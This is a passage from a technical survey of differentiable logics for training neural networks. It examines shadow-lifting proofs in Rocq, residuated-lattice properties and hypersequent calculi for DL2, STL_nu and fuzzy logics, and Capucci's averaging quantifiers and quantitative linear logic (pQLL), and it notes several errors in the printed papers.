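The Rocq definition requires $p > 0$, while the original only excludes $p = 0$. This makes no difference for product logic, whose truth values are never negative. But DL2's truth values are at most 0, so the lemma covers none of them. This gap is harmless, since the derivative of a sum is 1 everywhere.

The condition matters more for STL_ν, because if all the conjuncts have the same positive value, the network already satisfies the specification. The separate lemma about the formula for negative truth values also assumes $p > 0$, but STL_ν uses that formula only when the lowest value is negative. The lemma is therefore about the formula's derivatives at points where the logic never uses it. As printed, the lemmas together prove shadow-lifting for satisfied specifications, but not for violated ones.

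The calculation above works for any nonzero $p$, because the sign of $h$ alone determines which conjunct becomes the lowest. Replacing "$p > 0$" with "$p \ne 0$" in the statement would therefore give the theorem that the paper describes. The 2026 version still defines shadow-lifting with $p > 0$.

The theorem also covers only points where all the conjuncts are exactly equal, which training will hardly ever reach. The paper's printed definition omits this restriction, setting only the *other* conjuncts to $p$ and leaving the one that changes free. The Rocq definition sets all of them to $p$, as Varnai and Dimarogonas do. STL_ν doesn't satisfy the printed version, even when every conjunct is satisfied. For example, with $\nu = 1$ and one conjunct at 1, the conjunction rises to about 1.28 as the other improves from 1 to 2.28, then falls to 1.14 when the other reaches 4.

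The limit $1/(M+1)$ doesn't depend on $\nu$, but $\nu$ determines how far the good behaviour extends beyond equal values. In the earlier example, with truth values of $-0.2$ and $-0.3$, the derivative with respect to the better conjunct is positive when $\nu = 1$. When $\nu = 10$ it is about $-0.07$, so training would lower that conjunct's truth value even though the network still violates it. With $\nu = 10$ and the worse conjunct at $-0.3$, the derivative turns negative once the better conjunct rises above about $-0.26$.

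In its plans for future work, the group conjectures that the definition does not need to require equal conjuncts. This is true for DL2, because the derivatives are always 1, and for product logic as long as no other conjunct is 0. The examples above refute the conjecture for STL_ν.

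## 2025 to early 2026: lattices, proof rules and limited completeness

Rewriting a specification can change its loss, as replacing "A and True" with "A" does in STL_ν. A compiler that simplifies formulas must therefore use only laws that hold in the chosen logic. In February 2026 Affeldt and colleagues published *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, a longer version of their 2024 paper. It sorts the logics by their algebraic laws and gives rules for deriving one formula from another, with Rocq proofs that the rules are sound for the logics' numerical interpretations. By the paper's count, the development has grown from 4,281 lines to 9,372, although its file list adds up to 9,363. More than a third of those lines concern the proof rules.

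### Two conjunctions and the implication that fits

The 2026 syntax has two kinds of "and" and two kinds of "or". The lattice conjunction ∧ is the minimum in every logic except STL_ν. The monoidal conjunction ⊙ is the operation each logic is known for, such as multiplication in product logic and addition in DL2. For "or", ∨ is the maximum and ⊕ is the logic's own disjunction.

A *residuated lattice* is an ordered set of truth values with operations ∧, ∨, ⊙ and ⇒ and a special value 1, such that for all $x$, $y$ and $z$:

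- ∧ and ∨ are commutative and associative, and $x \wedge (x \vee y) = x = x \vee (x \wedge y)$;
- ⊙ is commutative and associative, and $x \odot 1 = x$;
- $x \odot y \le z$ exactly when $y \le (x \Rightarrow z)$.

Affeldt and colleagues add a distributive law for ∧ and ∨ and number the axioms R1 to R10, where R10 is the residuation law. The symbol 1 stands for the value that leaves a conjunction unchanged, which in DL2 is the number 0.

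Residuation makes the implication $x \Rightarrow z$ the largest $y$ for which the conjunction $x \odot y$ does not exceed $z$. In product logic, for instance, $0.8 \Rightarrow 0.4$ is 0.5, because $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

DL2 had no implication of its own, so Fischer and colleagues wrote "A implies B" as "not A or B". The 2026 paper gives DL2 a new implication on truth values, which run from $-\infty$ to 0:

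$$x \Rightarrow z \;=\; -\max(x - z,\, 0) \;=\; \min(z - x,\, 0).$$

One can check the residuation law by hand. Since ⊙ is addition, $x \odot y \le z$ means $x + y \le z$, or $y \le z - x$. Every truth value in DL2 is at most 0, so this condition is the same as $y \le \min(z - x, 0)$, which is $y \le (x \Rightarrow z)$. The paper's written proof treats the cases $x = z$ and $x > z$ but omits $x < z$, the case that depends on truth values being at most 0, and Rocq would not have accepted a proof with that omission.

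The new implication measures how much more the conclusion is violated than the premise. If the premise is violated by 0.2 and the conclusion by 0.3, the implication has the value −0.1.

### Which logic obeys which laws

The table gives the paper's results. "Dual" means that negation turns ⊙ into ⊕ and back, just as "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B". The symbol ⊥ is the constant "False", and STL_∞ is a new logic that STL_ν approaches as ν grows. STL_ν has neither ⊙ nor ⊕, so its entries are for its only conjunction.

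| Logic | Residuated lattice | ¬A equals A ⇒ ⊥ | ¬¬A equals A | ⊕ is dual to ⊙ | A ⊙ A equals A | Shadow-lifting | Sound proof rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yager | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | unknown |
| product | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
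| STL_ν | no | no | yes | – | yes | yes | none proposed |
| STL_∞ | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, without negation |

No logic can have "yes" in every column, because a differentiable conjunction can't be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting at once. Affeldt and colleagues regard the lattice laws, shadow-lifting and sound proof rules as the minimum for a logic that suits algebra, training and proof theory. Only product logic and DL2 meet this minimum.

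The laws are easy to prove for DL2 because its conjunction inherits them from addition. The group also checked counterexamples in Rocq for several negative entries. To show that Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logic are not idempotent, the group needed a formula whose value is neither 0 nor 1. They used "1 = 2", which has the value $\tfrac23$ under their scaled comparison.

### Boolean adequacy is still open

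In the 2026 paper, "soundness" refers to the proof rules, not to Boolean adequacy. Affeldt and colleagues leave Boolean adequacy for future work because comparisons between real numbers complicate it. They proved it in 2024 for a smaller language, but that theorem does not hold for some of the connectives they have since defined.

DL2's new implication can count a true formula as false. In the earlier example, "$a \le b$" is violated by 0.2 and "$a \le 1$" by 0.3. The formula "$a \le b$ implies $a \le 1$" is true in ordinary logic because its premise is false. But its DL2 value is −0.1, and under the 2024 theorem, every negative value counts as false. Training on this formula would penalise a network that already satisfies it. DL2's original implication, "not A or B", gives the correct value, 0.

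Gödel and product logic have a similar problem with negation. To make ¬A equal to A ⇒ ⊥, the 2026 paper gives ¬A the value 1 if A has the value 0, and the value 0 otherwise. Since "1 = 2" has the value $\tfrac23$, the true formula "not 1 = 2" has the value 0, which means completely false. This negation is also useless for training, because it is flat apart from one jump. The more familiar negation, $1 - u$, would give $\tfrac13$ and a usable slope, but residuation doesn't produce it in these two logics.

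### What STL_ν gains and loses at the limit

STL_ν fails the lattice laws because its conjunction isn't associative. However, that conjunction approaches the minimum as ν grows, and Affeldt and colleagues proved this limit in Rocq:

$$\lim_{\nu \to \infty} A_M(u_1, \dots, u_M) = \min(u_1, \dots, u_M).$$

When the lowest truth value, $u_{\min}$, is positive, the smooth average gives conjunct $i$ the weight $e^{-\nu \tilde u_i}$, where $\tilde u_i = (u_i - u_{\min})/u_{\min}$. Suppose $k$ conjuncts share the lowest value. Each has $\tilde u_i = 0$, so its weight is 1 for every ν. The other conjuncts have positive $\tilde u_i$, so their weights tend to zero as ν grows. The numerator therefore tends to $k\,u_{\min}$ and the denominator to $k$, so the average tends to $u_{\min}$. If $u_{\min}$ is negative, the weights are $e^{\nu \tilde u_i}$ with $\tilde u_i \le 0$, and they behave in the same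 way.

The Rocq version is longer because it has to prove that each of these small limits exists before combining them, and because it needed new lemmas about the minimum of a list. The group did not formalise the matching limit for disjunction, which follows by reversing the signs.

For truth values of −0.2 and −0.3, the conjunction is −0.265 at $\nu = 1$ and −0.297 at $\nu = 10$. The theorem says nothing about the speed of convergence, but a short calculation gives a bound. The function $t\,e^{-\nu t}$ never exceeds $1/(e\nu)$ for $t \ge 0$, so the gap between the conjunction and the minimum is at most

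$$\frac{(M - 1)\,|u_{\min}|}{e\,\nu}.$$

With ten conjuncts and $\nu = 10$, the bound is a third of $|u_{\min}|$.

Replacing the smooth average with the minimum gives STL_∞. Its conjunction is associative and its operations form a residuated lattice, but it loses shadow-lifting. As ν grows, the smooth average's derivative with respect to the larger of two unequal conjuncts tends to 0. When the conjuncts are equal, both derivatives stay at ½, but the minimum is not differentiable there.

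STL_∞ also needs infinite truth values. The unit of ⊙ must leave every value unchanged, and the only number that does this for the minimum is one at least as large as all the others, so the group added $+\infty$. The implication that residuation then requires is

$$x \Rightarrow z = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if } x \le z,\\ z & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If A stays at −0.2 and B rises from −0.3, the value of A ⇒ B rises with B, then jumps to $+\infty$ when B reaches −0.2. Gradient descent can't use a loss with such a jump.

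Affeldt and colleagues suggest that ν could switch between a continuous logic for training and a discrete one for reasoning. They write that STL_ν and STL_∞ together cover every property in their table, but neither satisfies the law that ¬A equals A ⇒ ⊥. A loss function also uses only one value of ν at a time, so if a compiler regrouped a conjunction by the laws of STL_∞ and training then used $\nu = 1$, the regrouping would change the loss.

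### Sequents that share their premises

A sequent $Q \vdash P$ consists of two lists of formulas, the premises $Q$ and the conclusions $P$. In DL2 it holds if the truth values of the premises add up to no more than those of the conclusions, and an empty list counts as 0. The commas on both sides mean ⊙, whereas in most calculi a comma on the right means "or". If A, B and C have truth values of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, the sequent $A, B \vdash C$ holds because −0.5 is less than −0.4.

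This arithmetic rules out some familiar proof steps. Ordinary logic allows contraction, which replaces two copies of a premise with one. In DL2, with A at −0.2 and B at −0.3, the sequent $A, A \vdash B$ holds but $A \vdash B$ doesn't. The same effect makes a repeated requirement count double in training. Gödel logic and STL_∞ can keep contraction because repeating a value doesn't change the minimum.

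Truth values lie on a line, so of any two formulas, one must have a value at least as high as the other. This means either $A \vdash B$ or $B \vdash A$ holds, but a single sequent can't express this because which one holds depends on the values. A hypersequent lists several sequents, separated by bars, of which at least one must hold, so $A \vdash B \mid B \vdash A$ expresses the ordering.

To derive it, one needs a rule that works on two sequents together. The communication rule is

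$$\frac{\mathcal{G} \mid X, U \vdash P \qquad \mathcal{G} \mid Y, V \vdash R}{\mathcal{G} \mid X, Y \vdash P \;\mid\; U, V \vdash R}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ stands for any further sequents. The rule derives the hypersequent below the line from the two above it by exchanging the premises $U$ and $Y$. Applying it to $B \vdash B$ and $A \vdash A$ gives $A \vdash B \mid B \vdash A$. The rules for implication and ∨ then turn this into the formula $(A \Rightarrow B) \vee (B \Rightarrow A)$, which logicians call prelinearity.

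To prove the rule sound for DL2, suppose that both hypersequents above the line hold. If one of the sequents in $\mathcal{G}$ holds, it also appears below the line, so there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, with small letters for the sums of truth values,

$$x + u \le p \qquad\text{and}\qquad y + v \le r.$$

The argument compares $y$ and $u$, the two sums that change places. If $y \le u$, then $x + y \le x + u \le p$, so $X, Y \vdash P$ holds. If $y > u$, then $u + v < y + v \le r$, so $U, V \vdash R$ holds. Either way, at least one sequent below the line is true. The proof for the whole calculus uses one such argument per rule and combines them by induction over derivations.

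A sound derivation of $B \vdash A$ guarantees that the loss of A never exceeds the loss of B, whatever the network's weights. An engineer could use it to replace specification A with the stricter B. The derivation does not establish that a loss of zero means the formula is true.

### The new calculi and their omissions

Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic already had hypersequent calculi. *Sequent and Hypersequent Calculi for Abelian and Łukasiewicz Logics*, by Metcalfe, Olivetti and Gabbay, gave one for Łukasiewicz logic and proved on paper that it was sound and complete. Affeldt and colleagues formalised the soundness of all three calculi for the first time. They cover both the minimal versions from the literature and versions with rules for the other connectives, except for ⊕ in product logic, because the other connectives can't define it.

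The extra rules follow from the minimal ones, but some derivations need a stronger rule for an implication on the left:

$$\frac{\mathcal{G} \mid Q \vdash P \mid Q, B \vdash A, P}{\mathcal{G} \mid Q, A \Rightarrow B \vdash P}$$

One obtains this rule by adding A ⇒ B as an extra premise to the first sequent, applying the ordinary implication rule to the other, and merging the two identical results. Affeldt and colleagues remark that paper proofs often use such a rule without stating it, though Metcalfe and colleagues give it as the basic rule of their calculus.

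The calculi for DL2 and STL_∞ are new. DL2's was the easiest to prove sound because its sequents are sums, and Rocq has a procedure that proves linear inequalities automatically. Product logic gives nonlinear inequalities, which the corresponding procedure sometimes can't prove without help. Neither procedure works for STL_∞ because neither handles $\pm\infty$, so the group proved each inequality by hand.

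The DL2 calculus has no rules for ⊥, negation or ⊕. DL2 has no value for "False", which is needed to define negation, and without negation the group had no dual for ⊙. The calculus therefore doesn't cover the disjunction that DL2 uses in training, which is the product of the violations. Its only disjunction is ∨, the maximum of the truth values, which passes a gradient to just one disjunct. A specification such as "advise weak left or strong left", with the loss that Fischer and colleagues gave it, is outside the calculus.

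The STL_∞ calculus has largely the same rules as Gödel's, again without negation. With the usual negation rule, one could derive $A, \neg A \vdash B$ for every B, so a contradiction would entail anything. But this sequent fails when A is 0.5 and B is −1, because the minimum of A and ¬A is then −0.5, which is greater than B. Affeldt and colleagues leave open whether to look for other rules or to change the negation.

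They propose no calculus for STL_ν with finite ν, because a sequent's commas join formulas without brackets, and in STL_ν the brackets matter. They suggest as a possible model the Lambek calculus, a system from linguistics that has a version without associativity.

None of the printed calculi has a rule for comparisons. In DL2, "$3 \le 1$" has the value −2 and "$3 \le 2$" has the value −1, so the sequent "$3 \le 1 \vdash 3 \le 2$" holds. The rules can't derive it because they treat the two comparisons as unrelated symbols. Any derivation of it would also work for every other pair of comparisons, including pairs for which the sequent fails. The 2023 paper dealt with this by adding a rule that decides comparisons between given numbers.

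### How little weak completeness implies

A calculus is complete if it derives every sequent that holds for all truth values. Affeldt and colleagues have not formalised completeness for any of the calculi. They rely on published proofs for the minimal fuzzy calculi, while completeness for DL2 and STL_∞ has not been proved even on paper.

The proof by Metcalfe and colleagues shows what a full completeness result involves. They begin with *abelian logic*, in which truth values can be any number and conjunction is addition. Given a hypersequent that always holds, they apply the rules for connectives backwards until only basic formulas are left. The remaining claim is that, whatever values these formulas take, at least one of several linear inequalities holds. This is true exactly when some whole-number multiples of the sequents add up to a sequent with identical lists on both sides. In $A \vdash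 B \mid B \vdash A$, for example, one copy of each adds up to $A, B \vdash A, B$. The rules for copying and splitting sequents can retrace that addition. A translation then extends the result to Łukasiewicz logic. DL2 also adds its truth values, so a similar argument might work there.

Instead of such a proof, Affeldt and colleagues offer *weak completeness*, which means that a calculus can derive whichever of the axioms R1 to R9 are relevant to its logic. They derived these axioms in the calculi for DL2 and STL_∞. A calculus that couldn't derive one of these true laws would be incomplete.

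Success is much less informative. The symbol ⇒ occurs only in R10, which the definition omits because it treats residuation as a property of the numbers rather than of the rules. The DL2 calculus would therefore remain weakly complete without its implication rules, although it could no longer derive even A ⇒ A. The axioms also don't distinguish between the logics. Gödel logic and DL2 both satisfy R1 to R9, but A entails A ⊙ A only in Gödel logic. A calculus that captured only what the two have in common would be weakly complete for both.

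### Printed passages that Rocq did not check

Rocq checks only the code, and in several places the paper's text can't be right as written. According to one sentence, for example, all four fuzzy logics have a negation for which ¬¬A equals A. The paper's own Rocq lemmas refute this for Gödel and product logic, where if A has the value 0.5, then ¬A is 0 and ¬¬A is 1.

A subtler case concerns the rule for splitting a sequent in Łukasiewicz logic:

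$$\frac{\mathcal{G} \mid X, Y \vdash P, R}{\mathcal{G} \mid X \vdash P \;\mid\; Y \vdash R}$$

The paper interprets both sides of a sequent here with Łukasiewicz conjunction, $x \odot y = \max(x + y - 1, 0)$. If both premises are "$3 = 1$", which has the value 0.5, and both conclusions are "$4 = 1$", which has the value 0.4, then each side of the sequent above the line has the value 0, so it holds. Each sequent below the line holds only if 0.5 is at most 0.4, so the rule turns a true hypersequent into a false one.

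Metcalfe and colleagues avoid this by shifting the truth values to run from −1 to 0 and adding them without a limit, instead of cutting the sums off at zero. The sequent above the line then means that −1 is at most −1.2, which is false, so the example no longer shows that the rule is unsound. All their rules are sound under this reading.

The theorem in the 2026 paper still holds. If one plain sum is at most another, the same is true after both are cut off at zero, so every hypersequent that the rules derive also holds under the printed definition. But the proof can't proceed rule by rule with that definition, although the paper's description suggests that it does. The Rocq lemma compares two values of the function `eval_luka`, which the paper describes as using ⊙ on both sides but doesn't define in print. Either the function computes plain sums, or the proof first establishes a stronger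 statement about them. Rocq would accept either version, but the theorem proved would be different in each case.

For Yager's logic, the printed definitions conflict with one result in the table. If A and B are both 0.5 and the parameter $p$ is 2, then ¬(A ⊙ B) is 0.29 and ¬A ⊕ ¬B is 0.19, so ⊕ is not dual to ⊙. The code must therefore define negation or ⊕ differently.

The paper also suggests why Yager's logic may have no calculus, in a remark without a Rocq proof. According to the remark, the logic lacks prelinearity, since for two formulas of value 0.5 and $p = 2$ the expression $(A \Rightarrow B) \vee (B \Rightarrow A)$ comes to about 0.86 instead of 1. The printed calculation is

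$$\big((1 - 0.5)^2 + 0.5^2\big)^{1/2} = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71,$$

so the figure is wrong. More seriously, the calculation uses "not A or B" in place of the implication in the paper's own table. That implication is 1 whenever the value of A is at most that of B. Since one of the two formulas must have a value at most that of the other, prelinearity always has the value 1. Metcalfe and colleagues note that every logic based on a t-norm has this property.

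Elsewhere the paper describes Yager's logic as isomorphic to Łukasiewicz's, which settles the entry marked "unknown" in the table. The function $u \mapsto 1 - (1 - u)^p$ preserves the order of truth values and turns Yager's ⊙ and ⇒ into those of Łukasiewicz, so a sequent built from these connectives holds for all truth values in one logic exactly when it does in the other. The minimal Łukasiewicz calculus, which has rules only for ⇒ and ⊥, is therefore also sound for Yager's logic, and it is complete by the result of Metcalfe and colleagues.

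## 2024 to 2026: quantifiers and quantitative linear logic

None of the calculi in the 2026 Rocq development has a rule for "for all" or "there exists". Robustness is a claim about every input in an ε-cube, so the logic expresses only the condition on the output, and a search for the worst input covers the range of inputs. Matteo Capucci, a researcher at the University of Strathclyde, has looked for quantifiers that would let the logic express the whole claim. He and four colleagues have also built quantitative linear logic, or pQLL, in which every proof has a number, and the number of the best proof determines the loss.

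### Averages in place of "for all"

The simplest truth value for "for all $x$" is the formula's lowest value over all $x$, but then only one input receives a gradient, as with the minimum of two conjuncts. DL2 avoids this for conjuncts by adding their values, but a cube contains infinitely many inputs, so their values can't simply be added. *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (Capucci, 2024) uses averages instead.

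Truth values here run from 0 (completely false) to ∞ (completely true), and 1 is the natural border between the two. The negation of $a$ is $1/a$. The implication from $b$ to $a$ is $a/b$, which is at least 1 when $a$ is at least $b$. Given a probability distribution over the domain and a number $p > 0$, the quantifiers are

$$\exists^p i.\; a(i) = \Big(\int a(i)^p\, di\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \forall^p i.\; a(i) = \Big(\int a(i)^{-p}\, di\Big)^{-1/p}.$$

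At $p = 1$, "there exists" is the ordinary mean and "for all" is the harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. If a formula has the value 4 on nine tenths of the domain and 0.1 on the rest, the mean is 3.61 and the harmonic mean is 0.82, so "there exists" is true and "for all" is false. As $p$ grows, the two averages approach the highest and lowest truth values, except that sets of inputs with probability zero have no effect on them. This exception doesn't matter for a continuous network and a uniform distribution, because a violation at one point extends to a small region around it.

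Capucci also considers sums, which behave like quantifiers but depend on the size of the domain. A hundred statements, each with the value 0.02, add up to 2, which would make "there exists" true although none of them is close to true.

The averages obey several laws of ordinary logic. One is that "for all $i$, $b_i$ implies $a$" means the same as "if some $b_i$ holds, then $a$". For example, let $a$ be 6 and let $b$ be 2 or 4 with equal probability. The two implications have the values $6/2 = 3$ and $6/4 = 1.5$, and their harmonic mean is 2. The arithmetic mean of $b$ is 3, and $6/3$ is also 2.

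Capucci started from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. People often describe it as a smooth way of picking out the maximum, and the quantifiers make that description precise. The formula "for all $x$, $f(x)$ implies $f(x^*)$" expresses that $f$ is highest at $x^*$. At $p = \infty$, the formula's value is at least 1 exactly when $x^*$ is a maximum. The value at $p = 1$ is $f(x^*)$ divided by the integral of $f$, which is softmax.

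Taking the negative logarithm turns truth values into losses, where lower is truer and 0 is the border. If $L(x)$ is the loss at input $x$, the loss of "for all" becomes

$$\frac{1}{p}\,\log \int e^{\,p L(x)}\, dx.$$

Averaging over inputs can make a false specification count as true. For example, take the earlier network $f(x) = 3x$ near the input 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and let $L(x) = 3\,|x - 1| - 0.2$. A third of the inputs in the cube violate the specification, by up to 0.1. With a uniform distribution, the loss of "for all" is still negative at $p = 1$ (−0.046) and $p = 10$ (−0.015), so the specification counts as true. By $p = 20$ the loss is 0.010, and as $p$ grows it approaches the worst violation, 0.1.

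A low loss for "for all" does limit how common large violations are. If that loss is $\ell$, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction $e^{-p(t - \ell)}$ of inputs have a loss of $t$ or more. In the example at $p = 10$, at most 32% of inputs can have a loss of 0.1 or more.

The quantifiers don't yet have a calculus, and Capucci explains why the obvious construction fails. It measures how far a formula φ entails a formula ψ by the value of "for all $x$, φ implies ψ". For entailments to chain together, the value for φ entailing σ should be at least the value for φ entailing ψ times the value for ψ entailing σ. This fails, for example, with two equally likely inputs and $p = 1$, when φ has the values 4 and ¼, ψ has the values 2 and ½, and σ has the value 1 at both. The first two entailments each have the value 0.8, so their product is 0.64, but φ entails σ only to degree 0.47. A second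 construction, which delays the averaging, fails because it has to compare a function's value at one point with an integral around that point.

In *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*, Capucci (December 2025) announced a talk that would sketch a new semantics for the quantifiers. The 2026 paper on pQLL still leaves the quantifiers to future work.

### The quantifiers in Rocq

In *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues describe a project to formalise these averages. They took this on because, by their account, Gödel's is the only known fuzzy logic that stays sound and complete with quantifiers, and its connectives don't suit gradient descent.

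Their Rocq code defines the average as the geometric mean at $p = 0$, the highest or lowest value (ignoring sets of probability zero) at $p = \pm\infty$, and the integral formula otherwise. The functions may take infinite values, which the existing library didn't fully support, so the group had to extend some of the library's definitions and generalise Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product. In the process, they found a bug in the definition of the power function.

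The project description lists ten properties that the group was still proving, and at least three of them need extra conditions:

- **The average at $p = 1$ is the expected value.** The definition takes absolute values, so a function that is always −1 has the average 1. This does no harm in the logic, where truth values are never negative.
- **Restricting a function to a smaller domain can't raise its average.** Let a function be 1 on half of the domain and 3 on the other half. At $p = -\infty$ the average is the lowest value, which rises from 1 to 3 when one keeps only the second half. It should rise, because "for all" is easier to satisfy on a smaller domain.
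- **The average is continuous in $p$.** If a function is 0 on half of the domain and ∞ on the other half, its average is ∞ for every positive $p$ and 0 for every negative $p$. Capucci had pointed out this jump and used two different geometric means at $p = 0$, one for each quantifier.

Rocq would not accept a proof of any of these without the missing condition. In related library work, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2025) report adding Lebesgue spaces, spaces of functions whose $p$-th powers have finite integrals, to the Mathematical Components libraries.

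### Proofs that carry a number

DL2's adequacy theorem only distinguishes zero loss from nonzero loss. It would still hold if a satisfied comparison had loss 0 and a comparison violated by $v$ had loss $1/v$, but gradient descent would then make violations grow. Capucci and colleagues therefore wanted a theorem about all values of the loss.

Their logic uses the same truth values, from 0 to ∞, but leaves out the quantifiers. The table gives its connectives. A and B have truth values $a$ and $b$, and their losses are $x = -\log a$ and $y = -\log b$.

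| Connective | Truth value (higher is truer) | Loss (lower is truer) |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | $(a^{-p} + b^{-p})^{-1/p}$ | $\frac1p \log(e^{px} + e^{py})$ |
| A ∨ B | $(a^p + b^p)^{1/p}$ | $-\frac1p \log(e^{-px} + e^{-py})$ |
| A ⊙ B | $ab$ | $x + y$ |
| not A | $1/a$ | $-x$ |

As the hardness $p$ grows, ∧ and ∨ approach the minimum and maximum of the truth values. The formula for ∨ is a *p-sum*, which is Yager's disjunction without the cap at 1. The loss of ∧ is the smoothed maximum that the Edinburgh group used in Isabelle, with $\gamma = 1/p$, so ∧ is associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent. "True" has the loss $-\infty$, so "A and True" has exactly the loss of A, and a compiler can safely replace it with A.

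In the numerical reading of pQLL, a sequent $A \vdash B$ also has a value, $b/a$, which is the truth value of the conclusion divided by that of the premise. Capucci and colleagues compare this value to an exchange rate. If a pizza costs 5 euros, the sequent from "one euro" to "pizza" has the value ⅕.

The calculus produces such numbers without knowing $a$ and $b$. Each axiom has a fixed *validity*, and each rule specifies how to combine the validities of its premises. For example, the axiom $A \vdash A$ has validity 1. The rule for a disjunction on the left is

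$$\frac{\Gamma, A \vdash \Delta \qquad \Gamma, B \vdash \Delta}{\Gamma, A \vee B \vdash \Delta}$$

and it combines the validities $r$ and $s$ of its premises into $(r^{-p} + s^{-p})^{-1/p}$.

To prove $A \vee A \vdash A$ at $p = 1$, one applies this rule to two copies of the axiom $A \vdash A$. The validity of the proof is

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac11 + \tfrac11} = \frac12.$$

The numerical reading gives the same result, because $A \vee A$ has the truth value $2a$, and $a/(2a)$ is ½. For other values of $p$, the validity is $2^{-1/p}$, which is about 0.93 at $p = 10$. The converse, $A \vdash A \vee A$, has a proof of validity 2 at $p = 1$, because the right rule for disjunction adds the validities of its premises.

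If φ ⊢ ψ has a proof of validity $r$, then by the soundness theorem, replacing φ with ψ raises the loss by at most $\log(1/r)$, whatever the network's weights. Replacing $A \vee A$ with $A$ therefore raises the loss by at most 0.69 at $p = 1$ and 0.07 at $p = 10$. The calculi that Affeldt and colleagues formalised cannot derive a rewriting that raises the loss slightly.

A sequent can have several proofs with different validities, and its *provability* is the supremum of those validities. Jan Pavelka had earlier used a similar idea. *New foundations of reasoning via real valued first order logics* recounts that he gave each proof a degree and took the supremum of the degrees over all proofs of a formula. This supremum matched the lowest truth value that the formula takes in any model.

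One rule of pQLL proves any sequent with validity 0. It is needed because the right rule for $A \vee B$ always requires a proof of each disjunct. To prove $A \vdash A \vee B$ when B is unrelated to A, one proves $A \vdash A$ with validity 1 and uses this rule to prove $A \vdash B$ with validity 0. The resulting proof has validity $1 + 0 = 1$. The rule doesn't make the logic inconsistent, because the provability of "False" is still 0.

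If every sequent with positive provability counts as provable, pQLL agrees with multiplicative additive linear logic, apart from some minor additions. In that logic, a proof can't freely copy or discard premises.

### Proofs without lemmas

A proof can derive a lemma A, then use A as a premise to derive something else. The cut rule joins these two parts and multiplies their validities. Capucci and colleagues prove a *cut-elimination* theorem, which gives a procedure for turning any proof into one without cuts whose validity is at least as high. Using a lemma therefore can't raise the validity above what cut-free proofs can reach, so there is no need to try every possible lemma to be sure of a sequent's provability.

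A good example is a lemma of the form $A \vee B$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the validities of the two proofs that establish the disjuncts, and let $c$ and $d$ be those of the proofs that start from A and from B. Without the lemma, one can go through A, with validity $ac$, or through B, with validity $bd$. The procedure chooses the better route, so the theorem needs the inequality

$$(a^p + b^p)^{1/p}\,(c^{-p} + d^{-p})^{-1/p} \;\le\; \max(ac,\, bd).$$

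Suppose that all four numbers are positive and finite and that $bd \le ac$. Then $b^p \le a^p c^p d^{-p}$, and adding $a^p$ to both sides gives

$$a^p + b^p \;\le\; a^p c^p\,(c^{-p} + d^{-p}).$$

Dividing by the bracket and taking the $p$-th root gives the inequality.

Removing a lemma can raise a proof's validity. At $p = 1$, $A \vdash A \vee A$ has a proof with validity 1 that uses the worthless proof in one branch. Joining this to the proof of $A \vee A \vdash A$, which has validity ½, yields a proof of $A \vdash A$ with validity ½. The procedure replaces this proof with the axiom, which has validity 1.

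In a proof without cuts, every formula is part of the sequent that the proof establishes. Capucci and colleagues use this to show that a finite search always finds a best proof.

### When the best proof gives the loss

pQLL can't derive everything that holds for numbers. For instance, $(A \odot B) \wedge (A \odot C)$ and $A \odot (B \wedge C)$ always have the same truth value, because multiplication distributes over the formula for ∧. The sequent from the first to the second should therefore have the value 1. But if A, B and C are unrelated basic propositions, its provability is 0. The calculus is complete only for a wider class of structures, which the authors call *softales*. One of these consists of the formulas themselves, ordered by provability, so this completeness result reveals little about losses.

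Losses require a narrower result, which Capucci and colleagues call *grounded completeness*. It assumes that every basic proposition $q$ has a known truth value $v$, and adds the axioms $\vdash q$ with validity $v$ and $q \vdash$ with validity $1/v$. A variant of one structural rule is also needed to handle the values 0 and ∞. The theorem is that the provability of $\vdash \varphi$ then equals the truth value of $\varphi$ for every formula $\varphi$.

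If two propositions have truth values 0.8 and 0.5, their conjunction at $p = 1$ has the value $1/(1.25 + 2) \approx 0.31$. The matching proof starts from the two axioms, with validities 0.8 and 0.5, and joins them by the rule for ∧, which combines the validities with the same formula. Every formula has a matching proof. The other half of the theorem, that no other proof has a higher validity, follows from soundness.

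The paper gives an example from probability. The basic propositions are the outcomes of a die roll, each with truth value ⅙, and $p = 1$, so "or" adds probabilities. "Even" then has the value ½, and "even and above 3" has the value ⅓. The sequent from "even" to "even and above 3" has provability ⅔, the conditional probability that a roll is above 3 given that it is even.

For a neural network, the basic propositions are the network's outputs at one input $x$ and the label of the training example. The loss of the proposition for output $i$ is the score $f_\theta(x)_i$. A comparison $s \le t$ has the loss $s - t$, which is negative when $s$ is less than $t$. A higher loss means a lower truth value, so the proposition for the class with the highest score is the least true, but comparisons between outputs still have the intended meaning. Robustness in its ε-δ form also needs propositions for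 δ and for the output at the original input. Grounded completeness allows these, although the paper's definition doesn't list them.

Write $L_p(\varphi)$ for the loss of φ at hardness $p$. The main theorem is

$$e^{-L_p(\varphi)} = \text{the provability of } \varphi \text{ from the axioms for } x \text{ and } f_\theta.$$

A loss of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a provability of 0.61. Capucci and colleagues present this as the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic, and as a formal reason why lowering the loss improves satisfaction. But that improvement is true by definition, because they define the degree of satisfaction as $e^{-L_p(\varphi)}$, which rises as the loss falls. The theorem adds that this degree is also the validity of the best proof, so no indirect derivation can make a specification look better satisfied than its loss implies.

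The theorem doesn't provide a new way to find the loss, because the axioms contain the network's outputs. One has to run the network on $x$ to write the axioms, and rewrite them whenever training changes the weights. The theorem also doesn't rule out the perverse loss $1/v$, since grounded completeness holds whatever numbers one gives the basic propositions. Choosing $s - t$ as the loss of $s \le t$ does rule it out.

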